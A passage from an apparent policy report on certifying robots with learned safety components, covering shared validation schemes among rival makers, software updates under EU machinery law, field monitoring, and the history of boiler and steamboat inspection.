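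Seven airlines joined initially, and more than 220 operators of all kinds have since joined, according to ASIAS. By September 2020, 41 airlines were supplying the data, and the FAA said they accounted for 99% of air carrier operations (HSToday). In 2014 the industry adopted the first safety measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without waiting for an accident. The measures dealt with aircraft that strayed from their departure routes.

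The ASIAS pool had large gaps in its early years. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) found that aircraft recordings covered only about 41% of airline operations. One airline captured 60% to 75% of its data because it lacked staff to download the rest. Airlines also put similar events into different categories. ASIAS did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes, and its timeline lists no study of that aircraft until 2019, after the first crash.

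The airlines' trust depends on a rule that FAA inspectors cannot use the confidential data. In the 2013 audit, 74% of the inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS thought that national trends from these data would improve their oversight. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2021) found that they still had no access to such trends. A memorandum described by the Flight Safety Foundation also bars its parties from using the data to measure any single contributor's safety. These rules probably bring in reports that airlines would otherwise withhold, but national trends would not identify any airline, so keeping them from inspectors seems too cautious.

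American nuclear utilities inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years, rate it and report confidentially to its management. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities own, requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad rating costs a utility money even though it isn't made public.

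Robot makers could agree to let insurers see confidential ratings by a common team of inspectors, which could help insurers set prices when they have few claims to go on. But the nuclear utilities had unusually good reasons to cooperate. According to a document from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the industry recognised that any one utility's actions affect all the others. In 1979 most utilities also had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing other utilities around their plants. If a humanoid injures someone, customers may distrust all humanoids, but they may also buy from a rival.

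A regulator may also do less of its own checking when an industry has peer review. In 1991 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, examined whether the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight. The NRC and INPO still work closely, and INPO helped prepare the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a national commission wanted the oil industry to set up its own version of INPO. Morse stresses in *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary for the British rail industry, that the commission meant this to supplement government regulation.

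### What assessors already exchange

Assessors see the products of many makers, so they can pool knowledge that the makers keep from one another. Article 40(2) of the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires notified bodies to share relevant information about negative results and, on request, about positive ones. The confidentiality rules in Article 49 do not override this duty, so a notified body cannot cite a maker's trade secrets as a general reason to withhold information. But Article 40 does not define "relevant" or set a deadline.

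Article 42 requires all notified bodies to take part in a coordination group, directly or through representatives. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery has a central committee and specialist groups for subjects such as woodworking machines, presses and safety components. When assessors repeatedly face the same question, the group can publish a recommendation sheet with a common answer. The sheets describe the problem in general terms and do not name the product involved. Under one sheet, an extra guard that the law did not require must still meet all the rules for guards, because a user may rely on it instead of switching the machine off.

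Under another sheet, CNB/M/00.230, a notified body that receives a certificate for an electrical component should consider how the machine uses the component, whether it serves a safety purpose there, and whether the certificate covers what the Machinery Regulation requires. Three robots with the same certified detector therefore still need separate checks of how each one uses it.

The coordination group's February 2026 list of specialist groups includes none for robots or machine learning. A temporary working group wrote the two sheets on learned safety functions. The duties to exchange information also cover only assessments under the Regulation, so a private certifier that refuses a voluntary certificate does not have to tell its competitors. As a result, much of what assessors learn about robots may never reach other assessors.

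### A scheme for three makers

Suppose three rival makers of mobile robots jointly own a person-detection module and want to share the cost of validating it. Over the life of the certificate, the large maker expects to sell 4,000 robots with the module, the medium maker 1,000 and the small maker 150.

They hire a trustee for a fixed fee. The trustee holds the shared file, sends the invoices, collects failure reports and picks the assessor, so that no maker can reward a lenient one. It should not certify the module itself, because it would then have a reason to play down failures. Access works in levels:

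- **All three makers** see the safety manual, the argument for the module, the test protocols, the miss rates and every warning.
- **The trustee and the assessor** also see how many robots each maker has sold, where each robot's cameras are, and who reported which failure.
- **Each maker alone** keeps its prices, customers and future models. It shows the rest of its robot's safety case only to its own assessor.

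Three makers split the €630,000 cost of the common validation. They do not tell one another their sales, so each maker's share depends on its sales band. A maker with up to 500 robots counts as one unit, one with up to 2,000 as two, and one with more than that as four. The three makers have seven units between them, so each unit costs €90,000. The large and medium makers also want tests in cold stores, which cost another €90,000. The small maker sells only to shops and does not pay for these tests.

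| Maker | Units | Common validation | Cold-store tests | Cost per robot | Cost per robot if it validated alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4 | €360,000 | €60,000 | €105 | €180 |
| Medium | 2 | €180,000 | €30,000 | €210 | €720 |
| Small | 1 | €90,000 | none | €600 | €4,200 |

If a fourth maker joins in the middle band and needs only the common validation, there are nine units and the price per unit falls to €70,000. The newcomer pays €140,000, of which the large maker gets €80,000 back, the medium one €40,000 and the small one €20,000. Waiting therefore saves the newcomer nothing on the common validation, although it avoids the risk that the module fails its assessment.

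The large maker is the most likely to refuse, because it would save only €75 per robot while helping a small competitor save €3,600. It would also learn less from the others' failures than they would from its own, because it has 78% of the robots. REACH can compel such a company to share, but no law compels robot makers to do so. The small and medium makers may have to offer it better terms, or find a customer who insists on a common module.

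Each maker has to tell the trustee within a day about any injury or near miss in which the module may have failed. It also reports every month how many hours its robots ran and how many people they failed to detect, even if the number is zero. The trustee checks these reports against the logs of a few robots picked at random. A maker that hides a failure pays a penalty, but the trustee should never stop sending it warnings, because that would endanger the people around its robots.

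A maker that leaves the pool can keep using the version it paid for while the certificate is valid. It gets no refund and must keep exchanging failure reports and warnings for as long as its robots are in service. It also pays its share of the cost of investigating any fault in a version it sold. Similarly, under REACH, a company that has stopped making a substance may still owe part of the cost of a later evaluation.

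### When one maker finds a fault

Suppose one of the medium maker's robots bumps into a worker in a hooded coat in a dim cold store. The scheme could handle it like this:

1. The medium maker stops relying on the module in its own robots, for example by making them drive slowly enough for their scanners alone to protect people. It reports the accident to the trustee.
2. The trustee sends the other makers and the assessor a warning that gives the module's version, the lighting, the clothing and what happened, but not the name of the maker or its customer.
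3. Each maker decides what to do about its own robots. The small maker's shops are brightly lit, but their customers wear hoods in winter, so it restricts its robots too until it knows more.
4. The assessor repeats the test with volunteers in hooded coats. It also checks whether the medium maker mounted the cameras as the safety manual requires.
5. If the module misses people even when it is mounted correctly, the assessor suspends or narrows the certificate for everyone, and the makers split the repair cost by units. If the mounting was wrong, the medium maker pays and the others can lift their restrictions.

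Removing names gives little protection in a group of three. The small maker has no robots in cold stores, so the large maker will know at once whose robot it was. The contract therefore also has to limit what the makers do with a warning. CANSO (2024), an association of air traffic control organisations, bars participants from using shared safety data for commercial, competitive, punitive or litigation purposes. Robot makers could copy the ban on competitive use to forbid salespeople from showing the warning to a rival's customer.

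Manufacturers should not copy CANSO's ban on using the data for oversight. The ban may suit data on general trends, but European law requires a manufacturer to inform the authorities when its machine presents a risk, and no private contract can remove this duty. A contract also cannot stop a court from ordering a manufacturer to give its failure reports to an injured person.

### The same error in every robot

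Sharing a module changes the pattern of failures as well as their number. Suppose each of the three makers develops its own detector, and each detector has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three detectors have one is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose the makers share a module and test it better, which cuts the chance of a serious flaw to 2%. Each robot is then less likely to have a flaw, but the chance that every robot has one is 160 times as high.

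The advantage of separate development is smaller in practice, because flaws are seldom independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 versions of a program that students had written separately from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Networks trained on the same public images also risk failing on the same inputs.

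Many competing carmakers bought airbag inflators from Takata and depended on its safety evidence, so they were all affected when it gave them false test data. The inflators' propellant could degrade in heat and humidity and then explode too violently, spraying metal fragments at the people in the car. The inflators killed more than 25 people in the United States and led to the recall of about 67 million airbags there. Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017.

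Sharing a module makes flaws easier to discover, provided that the makers report honestly. Suppose a flaw causes one dangerous failure per million hours, and each robot runs for 5,000 hours a year. With all 150 of its robots in service, the small maker would wait 16 months on average for its first failure. The three fleets together would have one about every two weeks. The small maker could then correct the flaw before any of its robots hurt someone.

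A conventional laser scanner is the best safeguard against a shared flaw, because it is unlikely to miss the same people as the module for the same reason. It also gives the makers a fallback when they have to switch the module off. Without it, they might have to stop 5,150 robots on the same day, and customers would press them to keep the robots running. ISO 13849 already requires designers to consider whether one cause could disable both channels of a redundant system, but it applies to a single machine. Somebody should consider the same question for whole fleets, and the trustee is best placed to do so. Makers that build on NVIDIA's safety platform already face this question.

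### What competition law allows

Rivals that cooperate on safety must still obey competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can impose heavy fines. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) advises chemical companies to exchange only the information that registration requires. They must not exchange prices, production costs, individual sales or plans for future products. ECHA also recommends that they write agendas and minutes for their meetings, keep to the agenda, and object in writing if someone raises a forbidden subject.

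When robot engineers meet, plans for future products are the information most likely to slip out. If the medium maker asks for the module to be tested at 3 metres a second, its rivals can guess that it is planning a faster robot. It should send the request to the trustee, which can have the test done without revealing who asked.

A 2021 case about diesel cars shows where the limit lies. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' technical cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. By the same reasoning, robot makers can probably agree on how to measure a detector's miss rate, but they cannot lawfully agree to offer no rate better than 1 in 1,000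 or to delay a repair.

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing outright, but they usually weigh the benefits of an exchange of information against the harm. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to do the same for joint research and testing. If the partners notify the government of their venture, a successful claimant can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The Act does not protect exchanges of sales or price data that the venture does not reasonably need.

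A trustee reduces the risk in both places, but a total can still reveal individual makers' figures. The three makers just meet ECHA's minimum of three inputs. Yet if the trustee published their total of 5,150 robots, the medium maker could subtract its own 1,000 and conclude that the large maker had sold nearly all of the other 4,150. If the small maker then left, the remaining two could calculate each other's sales exactly.

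American regulators used to offer a stricter rule of thumb, written for health care but also followed in other industries. It required at least five contributors, none supplying more than 25% of the total, and data at least three months old. The three makers would have failed this test. The regulators withdrew it in 2023, so meeting a numerical threshold no longer guarantees safety from antitrust action. The makers' trustee should publish failure rates without fleet sizes. It should also leave each maker free to repair its robots and warn its customers sooner than the others do.

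## Keeping the validation valid after software updates

A certificate covers one version of a robot's software, and a maker that updates it every month releases 60 versions in five years. Evidence about one version applies to the next only if the update doesn't affect the claim that the evidence supports. This is hard to show for a learned component, because retraining can change all of a network's parameters at once.

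An update can also introduce new weaknesses even when it improves the average score. Suppose the old network missed 30 people in 30,000 test images, nearly all of them in dim light. The new one missed only 12, but 10 of them were kneeling workers whom the old one had detected. For a customer whose staff kneel to fill the lower shelves, the update makes the robot more dangerous.

### A better detector that breaks the safety case

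The warehouse robot's base needed 1.09 metres to stop before hitting someone. Suppose the maker set its scanners to react at 1.2 metres, then released a new detector, the software that finds people's legs in the scanner readings. The new detector combines several scans instead of processing each one separately, so it can detect dark trousers that reflect little laser light and no longer misclassifies dust as a person. But combining the scans adds 0.1 seconds to the reaction time.

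During that extra time, the person and the robot keep approaching each other, which adds (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.1 = 0.26 metres. The required distance is now

1.6 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.35 metres.

The robot now detects more people, but it may brake too late to avoid hitting someone it has detected. Testing the detector alone would not reveal this problem. The delay also increases the distance the arm needs from 2.0 to 2.19 metres.

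The maker has to change something besides the detector. It can set the scanners to react at a greater distance, though the robot will then stop more often in narrow aisles, or it can limit the base to 0.75 metres a second. If the brakes slow the base at the same rate as before, the lower speed reduces the required distance to 1.11 metres.

### From a change to a release

The maker can handle each update in six steps:

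1. Classify the change by what it could affect, not by how much code it alters.
2. Trace which claims in the safety case depend on the changed part.
3. Rerun the tests behind those claims.
4. Decide whether the assessor has to return.
5. Release the update to a few robots first.
6. Monitor those robots, and later the whole fleet, against limits chosen in advance.

The trace from the slower detector leads to the claims that the base stops before it hits a person and that the arm does so when the scanners can see the person's legs. The maker can keep its evidence that the robot stops on contact, because that ability does not depend on the scanners.

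| Type of change | Example | What the maker repeats | Does the assessor return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on safety functions or assumptions of use | New layout for the operator's screen | A check that the change really is separate | No |
| Affects an assumption of use | New task planner that picks beside pallets more often | The count of how often people lean over pallets | Yes, if the count exceeds the limit in the safety case |
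| Retrains a learned safety component | More training images of people in hoods | The network's tests and response times | Yes, unless the assessor has approved such changes in advance |
| Alters the timing, logic or hardware of a safety function | The slower detector | Distance calculations, stopping tests and fault injection | Yes |
| Adds a new use | Driving outdoors | Everything, starting with the hazard list | Yes |

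The task planner is the easiest of these to misclassify because it performs no safety function. The safety case assumed that someone leans over a pallet beside the robot once every 500 hours. If the new planner raises this to once every 100 hours, the same network, which misses 1 in 1,000 people, will miss ten people per million hours instead of two, which is outside the range for performance level c.

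A retrained network needs new test subjects. If the maker tests every version on the same recorded approaches and keeps the one with the best score, it gradually fits the network to those recordings. Staging 3,000 new approaches takes 100 hours, or 1,200 hours a year for monthly updates. The old recordings are still useful for checking that the network has not lost an ability, especially if they include every person that an earlier version missed.

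A staged release limits how many people a bad update can endanger, but it provides little evidence about rare situations. Ten robots that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulate about 1,900 hours in two weeks. If people cross a robot's path twice an hour, the robots will encounter about 3,800 crossings. If the update makes them fail to stop at 1 in 1,000 crossings, there is a 98% chance of seeing at least one failure. But workers will lean over a pallet beside those robots only about four times in the same two weeks, so the trial provides almost no evidence about the camera-controlled stop.

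The maker should also keep the previous version and its settings ready to restore together. Restoring only one of them could cause an accident, because the new detector is dangerous with the old 1.2-metre setting.

### Changes to an approved type

The European Union's Machinery Regulation treats updates differently depending on how the maker first showed conformity. Most robot makers declare conformity themselves. They must keep later robots of the same series in conformity when the design or the standards change, and keep the declaration up to date, but no outside body checks each update.

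If a notified body has examined the type, the maker must inform it of modifications to that type. These need additional approval, which the notified body gives as an addition to the certificate. The maker must also report changes to the technical documentation "that may affect" conformity or the certificate's conditions. It is unclear whether those words also limit the duty to report changes to the type itself. If they do not, a maker that retrains its detector every month needs twelve additions a year. Even at €10,000 each, they would cost €120,000.

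Medical device makers face a similar burden. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, they often sell products with a network that never changes, to avoid the cost and paperwork of reassessment. This makes the certificate easier to maintain, but the network may become less accurate as its surroundings change, for example when a warehouse introduces new uniforms or different lighting.

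A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advises in recommendation CNB/M/00.518 that this period starts on the date of issue, although makers can use the certificate only from 20 January 2027. A certificate issued on 20 July 2026 can therefore be used for at most four and a half years.

To renew the certificate, the maker must apply between twelve and six months before it expires. If the maker misses this window, the notified body can approve the type again, but the original expiry date still applies. If neither the type nor the state of the art has changed, the notified body renews the certificate without new tests. The body also has to follow technical progress during the certificate's five years and investigate if an advance suggests that the approved type may no longer comply, even if the maker hasn't changed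 its detector.

### Substantial modification

Another rule covers changes to machines after their sale. A physical or digital change is a "substantial modification" only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

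Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to carry out the appropriate conformity assessment. Non-professionals who modify a machine for personal use are exempt. Suppose a warehouse operator installs another company's software to make its robots drive at 2 metres a second, and has to add scanners and reprogram the safety controller. The operator would then legally be the manufacturer of the modified robots, and the original maker's declaration would not cover the change.

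The slower detector is probably not a substantial modification, even though it could lead to an injury. This is because the maker planned the update and the remedy is a different scanner setting, not an additional device. The maker would still have to correct the robots under its general duty to act when it has reason to believe they do not conform.

The exception for planned changes has no stated deadline for making the plan. If a plan made the week before an update's release counted, hardly any of the maker's own updates could be substantial modifications. It would make more sense to require the maker to describe the change and its risks before selling the robot. The approved chapters of the European Commission's guide do not cover the subject, which IBF Solutions lists among a subgroup's tasks.

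The AI Act is clearer about when a new assessment is needed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 43(4) requires one after a substantial modification, unless the provider defined the change during the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. The Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be. The exception also does not automatically apply to machinery, because the amending text in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the parts of the AI Act that future machinery rules must reflect, and Article 43 is not among them.

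A transitional rule could discourage improvements to robots that fall directly under the AI Act, which may include some home humanoids. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a model before the cut-off date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. A significant design change ends the exemption, according to a recital in the European Union's 2026 amendment. A maker might therefore delay adding a better detector to avoid a full assessment.

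### What the robot has to record

Section 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation's Annex III requires two kinds of records:

- **Software versions and interventions:** a log of the safety software uploaded after the sale and of data about interventions, available for five years after each upload.
- **Safety decisions:** data on how software-based safety systems reached their decisions, kept for one year after collection. This applies to machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic that can operate with varying levels of autonomy.

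With monthly updates, the version log covers about 60 releases at any time. It can show that a robot was running the slower detector when it hit someone. The record of decisions can then help show whether the detector missed the person or the robot braked too late.

Trade unions worry about accidents that leave no such records. Social Europe describes an imaginary accident in which a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI caused the failure. The duty to record safety decisions partly addresses this concern, but it may not cover a forklift with a frozen network, because this rule also depends on the disputed meaning of "self-evolving".

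Even if the duty applies, both records are kept only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The Regulation gives the injured worker and the safety representative no right to see them. One year of storage is also short, since the EU's Product Liability Directive generally gives an injured person three years to sue. A buyer can ask in the contract for longer storage and for access after an accident.

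### Approving the process instead of the product

Full quality assurance, which the Regulation calls module H, makes frequent updates easier because the maker must report planned changes in its quality system, but not every new product version. The maker can retrain a network every month without asking for approval, provided it follows the procedures that the notified body approved. The Regulation sets no five-year limit on the approval of the quality system.

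The drawback is that no outsider examines each network before its release. The notified body first reviews the technical documentation for one model in each category, and its later audits may concentrate on paperwork, as they did at the implant maker PIP. If it finds that a robot no longer complies, it can suspend the approval of the whole quality system, but it may hesitate because this would also stop the maker from selling other robots under the same approval.

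American medical device regulation has a third arrangement, the predetermined change control plan, which the maker submits with its application for a new device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it covers without a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a plan describes the modifications, sets out a protocol with acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and assesses the benefits and risks.

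One product updated in this way is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for recognising patients with the disease and ruling it out in others. The developers tested it on a locked dataset from patients who were not in the training data. They also compared its subgroup results with those of the previous version to confirm that it was not inferior.

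The fixed targets are important because quality can slip if each update is compared only with the previous version. Suppose a detector misses 0.3 people in 1,000, and the maker accepts any update whose miss rate is at most 10% higher than the previous version's. After 13 updates, the miss rate could be 0.3 × 1.1¹³ ≈ 1.04 in 1,000, more than three times the original rate and above the limit in the safety case.

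A plan for the warehouse robot's camera network could allow retraining on new images from the same cameras. Every version would have to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 people in new tests, respond within 0.1 seconds and do no worse for people who kneel or wear hoods. A similar plan for the scanner software could set the same 0.1-second limit on reaction time. The slower detector would exceed it, so the maker would have to go back to the assessor.

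| Arrangement | What the outside body approves | What happens when the maker retrains | What no outsider checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type examination | One design | The notified body approves an addition to the certificate | Changes the maker does not report |
| Module H | The maker's design and test procedures | The maker follows those procedures | Each new network |
| Change control plan | One design and a range of future changes | The maker follows the plan | The test results for each covered change |

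Type examination suits a safety controller that changes once every few years. A change control plan suits a network the maker retrains often for the same task, because its limits are specific to the product. The plan helps less with innovative products, since it covers only changes the maker can foresee when applying.

The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent procedure, but a maker that uses module H could write such a plan into its quality system. The notified body could approve the limits along with the rest of the system and run its own tests on a few releases it chooses each year. This combination would probably work best for robots with monthly updates, though it still relies on the maker to report failed tests honestly.

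### When field data should stop the robots

Accidents are too rare to be the main warning sign. The maker calculated 2.9 dangerous failures per ten million hours for the scanner-controlled stop. A fleet of 200 robots runs a million hours a year, so the expected number of failures is 0.29 a year. Even if the calculation is right, there is a 25% chance of at least one failure in a year, but only about a 3.5% chance of two or more. A second failure within a year would therefore be strong evidence that the figure is wrong, but by then two people might have been injured.

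The maker can learn faster by comparing what each robot's cameras and scanners detect. In a week, people cross the paths of the 200 robots about 38,000 times. If the camera network misses 1 in 1,000 people whom the scanners detect, it misses about 38 a week. A rise to 80 after an update would be obvious within days, and the scanners would still have stopped the robots. The comparison does not work for people whose legs are hidden behind a pallet, so the maker still needs staged tests for those cases.

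Regulators can overlook a gradual decline. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after its release, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture it, because a slow loss of accuracy is not a reportable event. A robot maker should therefore send its assessor regular miss rates as well as accident reports. They could agree on triggers like these:

- **An injury, or contact that the robot should have prevented:** the maker stops relying on the affected function throughout the fleet until it knows the cause.
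- **A stop that takes longer than the safety case allows:** the owner takes that robot out of service.
- **Twice the expected number of misses in a week:** the maker halts the release and restores the previous version.
- **An assumption of use that no longer holds:** the maker restricts the robot at the sites concerned and reviews the claim.

Whatever the parties agree, European law requires a maker to correct, withdraw or recall its robots immediately if it has reason to believe they do not conform. If the robots also present a risk, the maker must immediately inform the authorities in every member state where it sold them. That provision does not separately require the maker to tell the robots' owners, so buyers should include that duty in the contract. A notified body must report suspensions to its supervising authority, as it does refusals. Makers that share a component would also warn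 one another through their trustee.

Withdrawing a type-examination certificate stops the maker from selling more robots of that type, but it does not by itself remove the ones already in use. For those, the authorities can require the maker to make a correction by a set deadline. If the maker does not comply, the authorities must ensure that the robots are restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and must inform the public. They can also order action against a robot that meets every requirement but still presents a risk.

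The maker can make some of these corrections quickly in software, but an emergency fix is itself an update and can introduce new errors. The maker can have the assessor approve, in advance, a restricted mode in which the base drives slowly and the arm stays folded. It can then switch the fleet to that mode within hours and take the time to test a proper repair.

Some owners will keep their robots offline or refuse a fix that slows the robots down. If 180 of 200 robots install the fix in the first week, the maker still has to find the other 20. The sales contract could let the maker limit the speed of any connected robot that has not installed a safety fix by a certain date. The maker would have to recall any robot that never connects or send a technician to update it.

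## Judging the model by the record of machinery certification

Outside inspectors have checked industrial machines since the 1850s, and accidents often became rarer in the following decades. Materials, laws and working habits improved at the same time, so it is hard to show that inspection was the reason. The clearest historical evidence comes from American steamboats. Inspection had no measurable effect while boat owners paid the inspectors, but explosions fell sharply after the government began paying them and prescribed a pressure test.

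### Boilers in Britain

A steam boiler explodes when the pressure exceeds what its metal can hold, for instance because the plates have corroded or the water has run low. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, describes attendants who put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Recorded explosions roughly doubled every decade, partly because steam power spread and record-keeping improved:

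| Decade | Recorded explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1830s | 42 | 77 |
| 1840s | 104 | 209 |
| 1850s | 248 | 486 |
| 1860s | 483 | 710 |

In 1855, steam users in Manchester founded an association that sent engineers to inspect its members' boilers. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. The engineers could only advise, and the association lost no money if a boiler it had inspected blew up. Some owners wanted financial cover too, so from 1859 insurance companies sold policies that included inspection. The association objected that insurance would make owners careless, but competition forced it to offer its own financial guarantee in 1864.

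Neither the association nor the insurers could shut down a dangerous boiler. An insurer could refuse to renew the policy, but some owners kept using rejected boilers, occasionally with disastrous results. Owners also disliked stopping production for an inspection, so the inspector sometimes saw only the outside of the boiler. In 1870, fewer than 20,000 of Britain's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers had independent inspection, and evidence to Parliament suggested that the owners who paid for it were the careful ones. In the example of voluntary robot certification, the makers of the most dangerous robots also stayed out.

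Deaths from boiler explosions fell from 71 a year in the 1860s to about 39 a year between 1880 and 1885, although far more boilers were in use. Private inspection may have helped, but it covered too few boilers in 1870 to be the obvious explanation. Bartrip lists several others: mild steel began to replace weaker wrought iron in 1865, boiler makers started to drill and rivet by machine, and an 1880 law made employers more liable for injuries. Most of the decline came before an 1882 act that provided for the investigation of explosions but not for inspection.

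The inspection companies helped keep inspection voluntary. In 1869, directors of one insurer lobbied members of Parliament about a bill for compulsory government inspection, which its sponsors then withdrew. Two years later, a parliamentary committee rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it feared owners would feel less responsible for safety. The committee's chairman also helped run the Manchester association as a member of its committee. Private robot assessors could have a similar reason to oppose a public inspectorate that might replace them.

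### Two ways to pay a steamboat inspector

American steamboats allow a better test because Congress tried two systems. Under an act of 1838, federal judges appointed inspectors, and boat owners paid them $5 per inspection, their only income from the job. The act did not specify what they should check. In 1852, Congress created a government-funded inspection service. Once a year, its inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working level. Water stores little energy under pressure, so a weak boiler would leak or crack instead of exploding.

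Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compared steamboat explosions on the western rivers with the distance that passengers and crews travelled each year from 1825 to 1860. The act of 1838 had no measurable effect. From 1853 to 1860, there were on average about 2.4 explosions per billion person-miles, 63% fewer than the figure of about 6.4 expected if the earlier trend had continued.

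Explosions had already fallen steeply, from 80 per billion person-miles in 1825 to fewer than 6 in 1851, without any effective inspection. Shortly before 1852, many boats also acquired pumps that kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat stood at a dock, which was when most explosions happened. Langlois and colleagues therefore checked whether the sudden improvement had begun in 1848 or 1850, and found no sign that it had. They did find weaker signs of a break in 1854 and 1856, so the act of 1852 fits the data best, but the exact date of the change is uncertain.

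The 1852 act also introduced licences for engineers and pilots, so these figures cannot separate the effect of the new paymaster from that of the new test. Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the test. Boats that carried no passengers stayed under the old system for many years, so comparing them with passenger boats would have given stronger evidence than comparing periods before and after the act.

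### The insurer that inspected

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together, so it had to pay if an inspector missed a crack and the boiler exploded. According to the company's own account, *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, its founders expected insurance to encourage owners to have their boilers inspected and to guarantee the quality of the inspections.

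Suppose a more careful inspection costs an extra amount k and lowers the chance of an explosion by Δp. An insurer that would have to pay out C gains from the extra care if

Δp × C > k.

Suppose a careful inspection costs an extra $30 (k) and reduces the chance of a payout by 1 in 200 (Δp). If the policy covers $10,000, the inspection saves the insurer $50 in payouts on average, so the insurer should do it. A certifier that charges a fixed fee and pays nothing after an accident would lose $30 by doing the same inspection. It may still be careful to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits, but neither makes it pay automatically for each mistake.

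The insurer's incentive to inspect carefully depends on how much of the harm it covers. With a policy of $4,000, the careful inspection would save the insurer only $20, even if an explosion could destroy the factory. British owners often bought nominal policies of perhaps £100 to get cheap inspections, and Bartrip found that insurers sometimes did not think such a small risk worth inspecting. A robot insurer that covered damage to the robot but not injuries to visitors would have little reason to look for dangers to visitors.

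Hartford's early policies were also small. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, from around 1916, gives the example of a plant with two boilers that would have paid $40 a year for $4,000 of cover. By then, cover of several hundred thousand dollars was no longer unusual, and policies also covered deaths and injuries. Inspection took up about half of all premium income. Fitch warned that insurers that tried to save much on inspection risked a disproportionate rise in losses.

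The formula that Fitch considered the most satisfactory basis for a yearly premium in dollars was

2M + N(0.10M + 25) + L,

where M is the cover in thousands of dollars, N is the number of boilers and L allows for higher inspection costs in some districts. The $25 per boiler pays for inspection and overheads. With two boilers and $20,000 of cover, the premium is $94 plus L, of which $50 is for inspection and overheads. An inspector spends more time per boiler when a district has only a few scattered plants, and the same would be true of a robot insurer whose customers each owned one cleaning robot.

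In 1915, inspectors found 178,992 defects in American boilers and considered 22,077 of them dangerous. Nobody knows how many explosions the inspectors prevented. They prevented about 220 that year if 1 in 100 of the dangerous defects would have caused an explosion, but only about 22 if the rate was 1 in 1,000. Modern counts of violations have the same problem, although the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors describes them as a way to show how many incidents inspections have prevented.

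The record of Hartford's first decades is not encouraging, since the national total of boiler explosions had not fallen two decades after the company began. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in 1881 that Hartford had recorded 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the United States in 1880. *Steam*, a handbook from the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, gives 198 explosions for 1887 and a similar average for the ten years before. The counts are uncertain, since ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives only 159 for 1880. But the number of boilers was growing and Hartford insured only some of them, so its customers may have done much better.

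### Boiler codes and state laws

Insurance alone left many American boilers uninspected. In 1869, Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* called for compulsory inspection and said that existing state supervision amounted to almost nothing. Effective laws came much later. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, after a boiler explosion in March 1905 destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton and killed 58 people.

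The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) then published a common standard, its boiler code, in 1915. The first edition was a single book of 114 pages (ASME has a short history of it). The code became binding only where a state adopted it, and each state had its own inspectors. In December 1919, Ohio's chief boiler inspector and six colleagues founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Its aim, according to the board, was "one code, one inspector, and one stamp".

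States could keep using the insurers' inspectors. Under a bill from the Maine Legislature, the state would authorise an insurance company's inspectors to act as special inspectors if they passed an examination or held an equivalent certificate. Such an inspector works for a company that loses money after an explosion, but also depends on the state for permission to work. Most robot assessors also depend on permission to work, through accreditation or notification, but do not work for a company that loses money after an accident.

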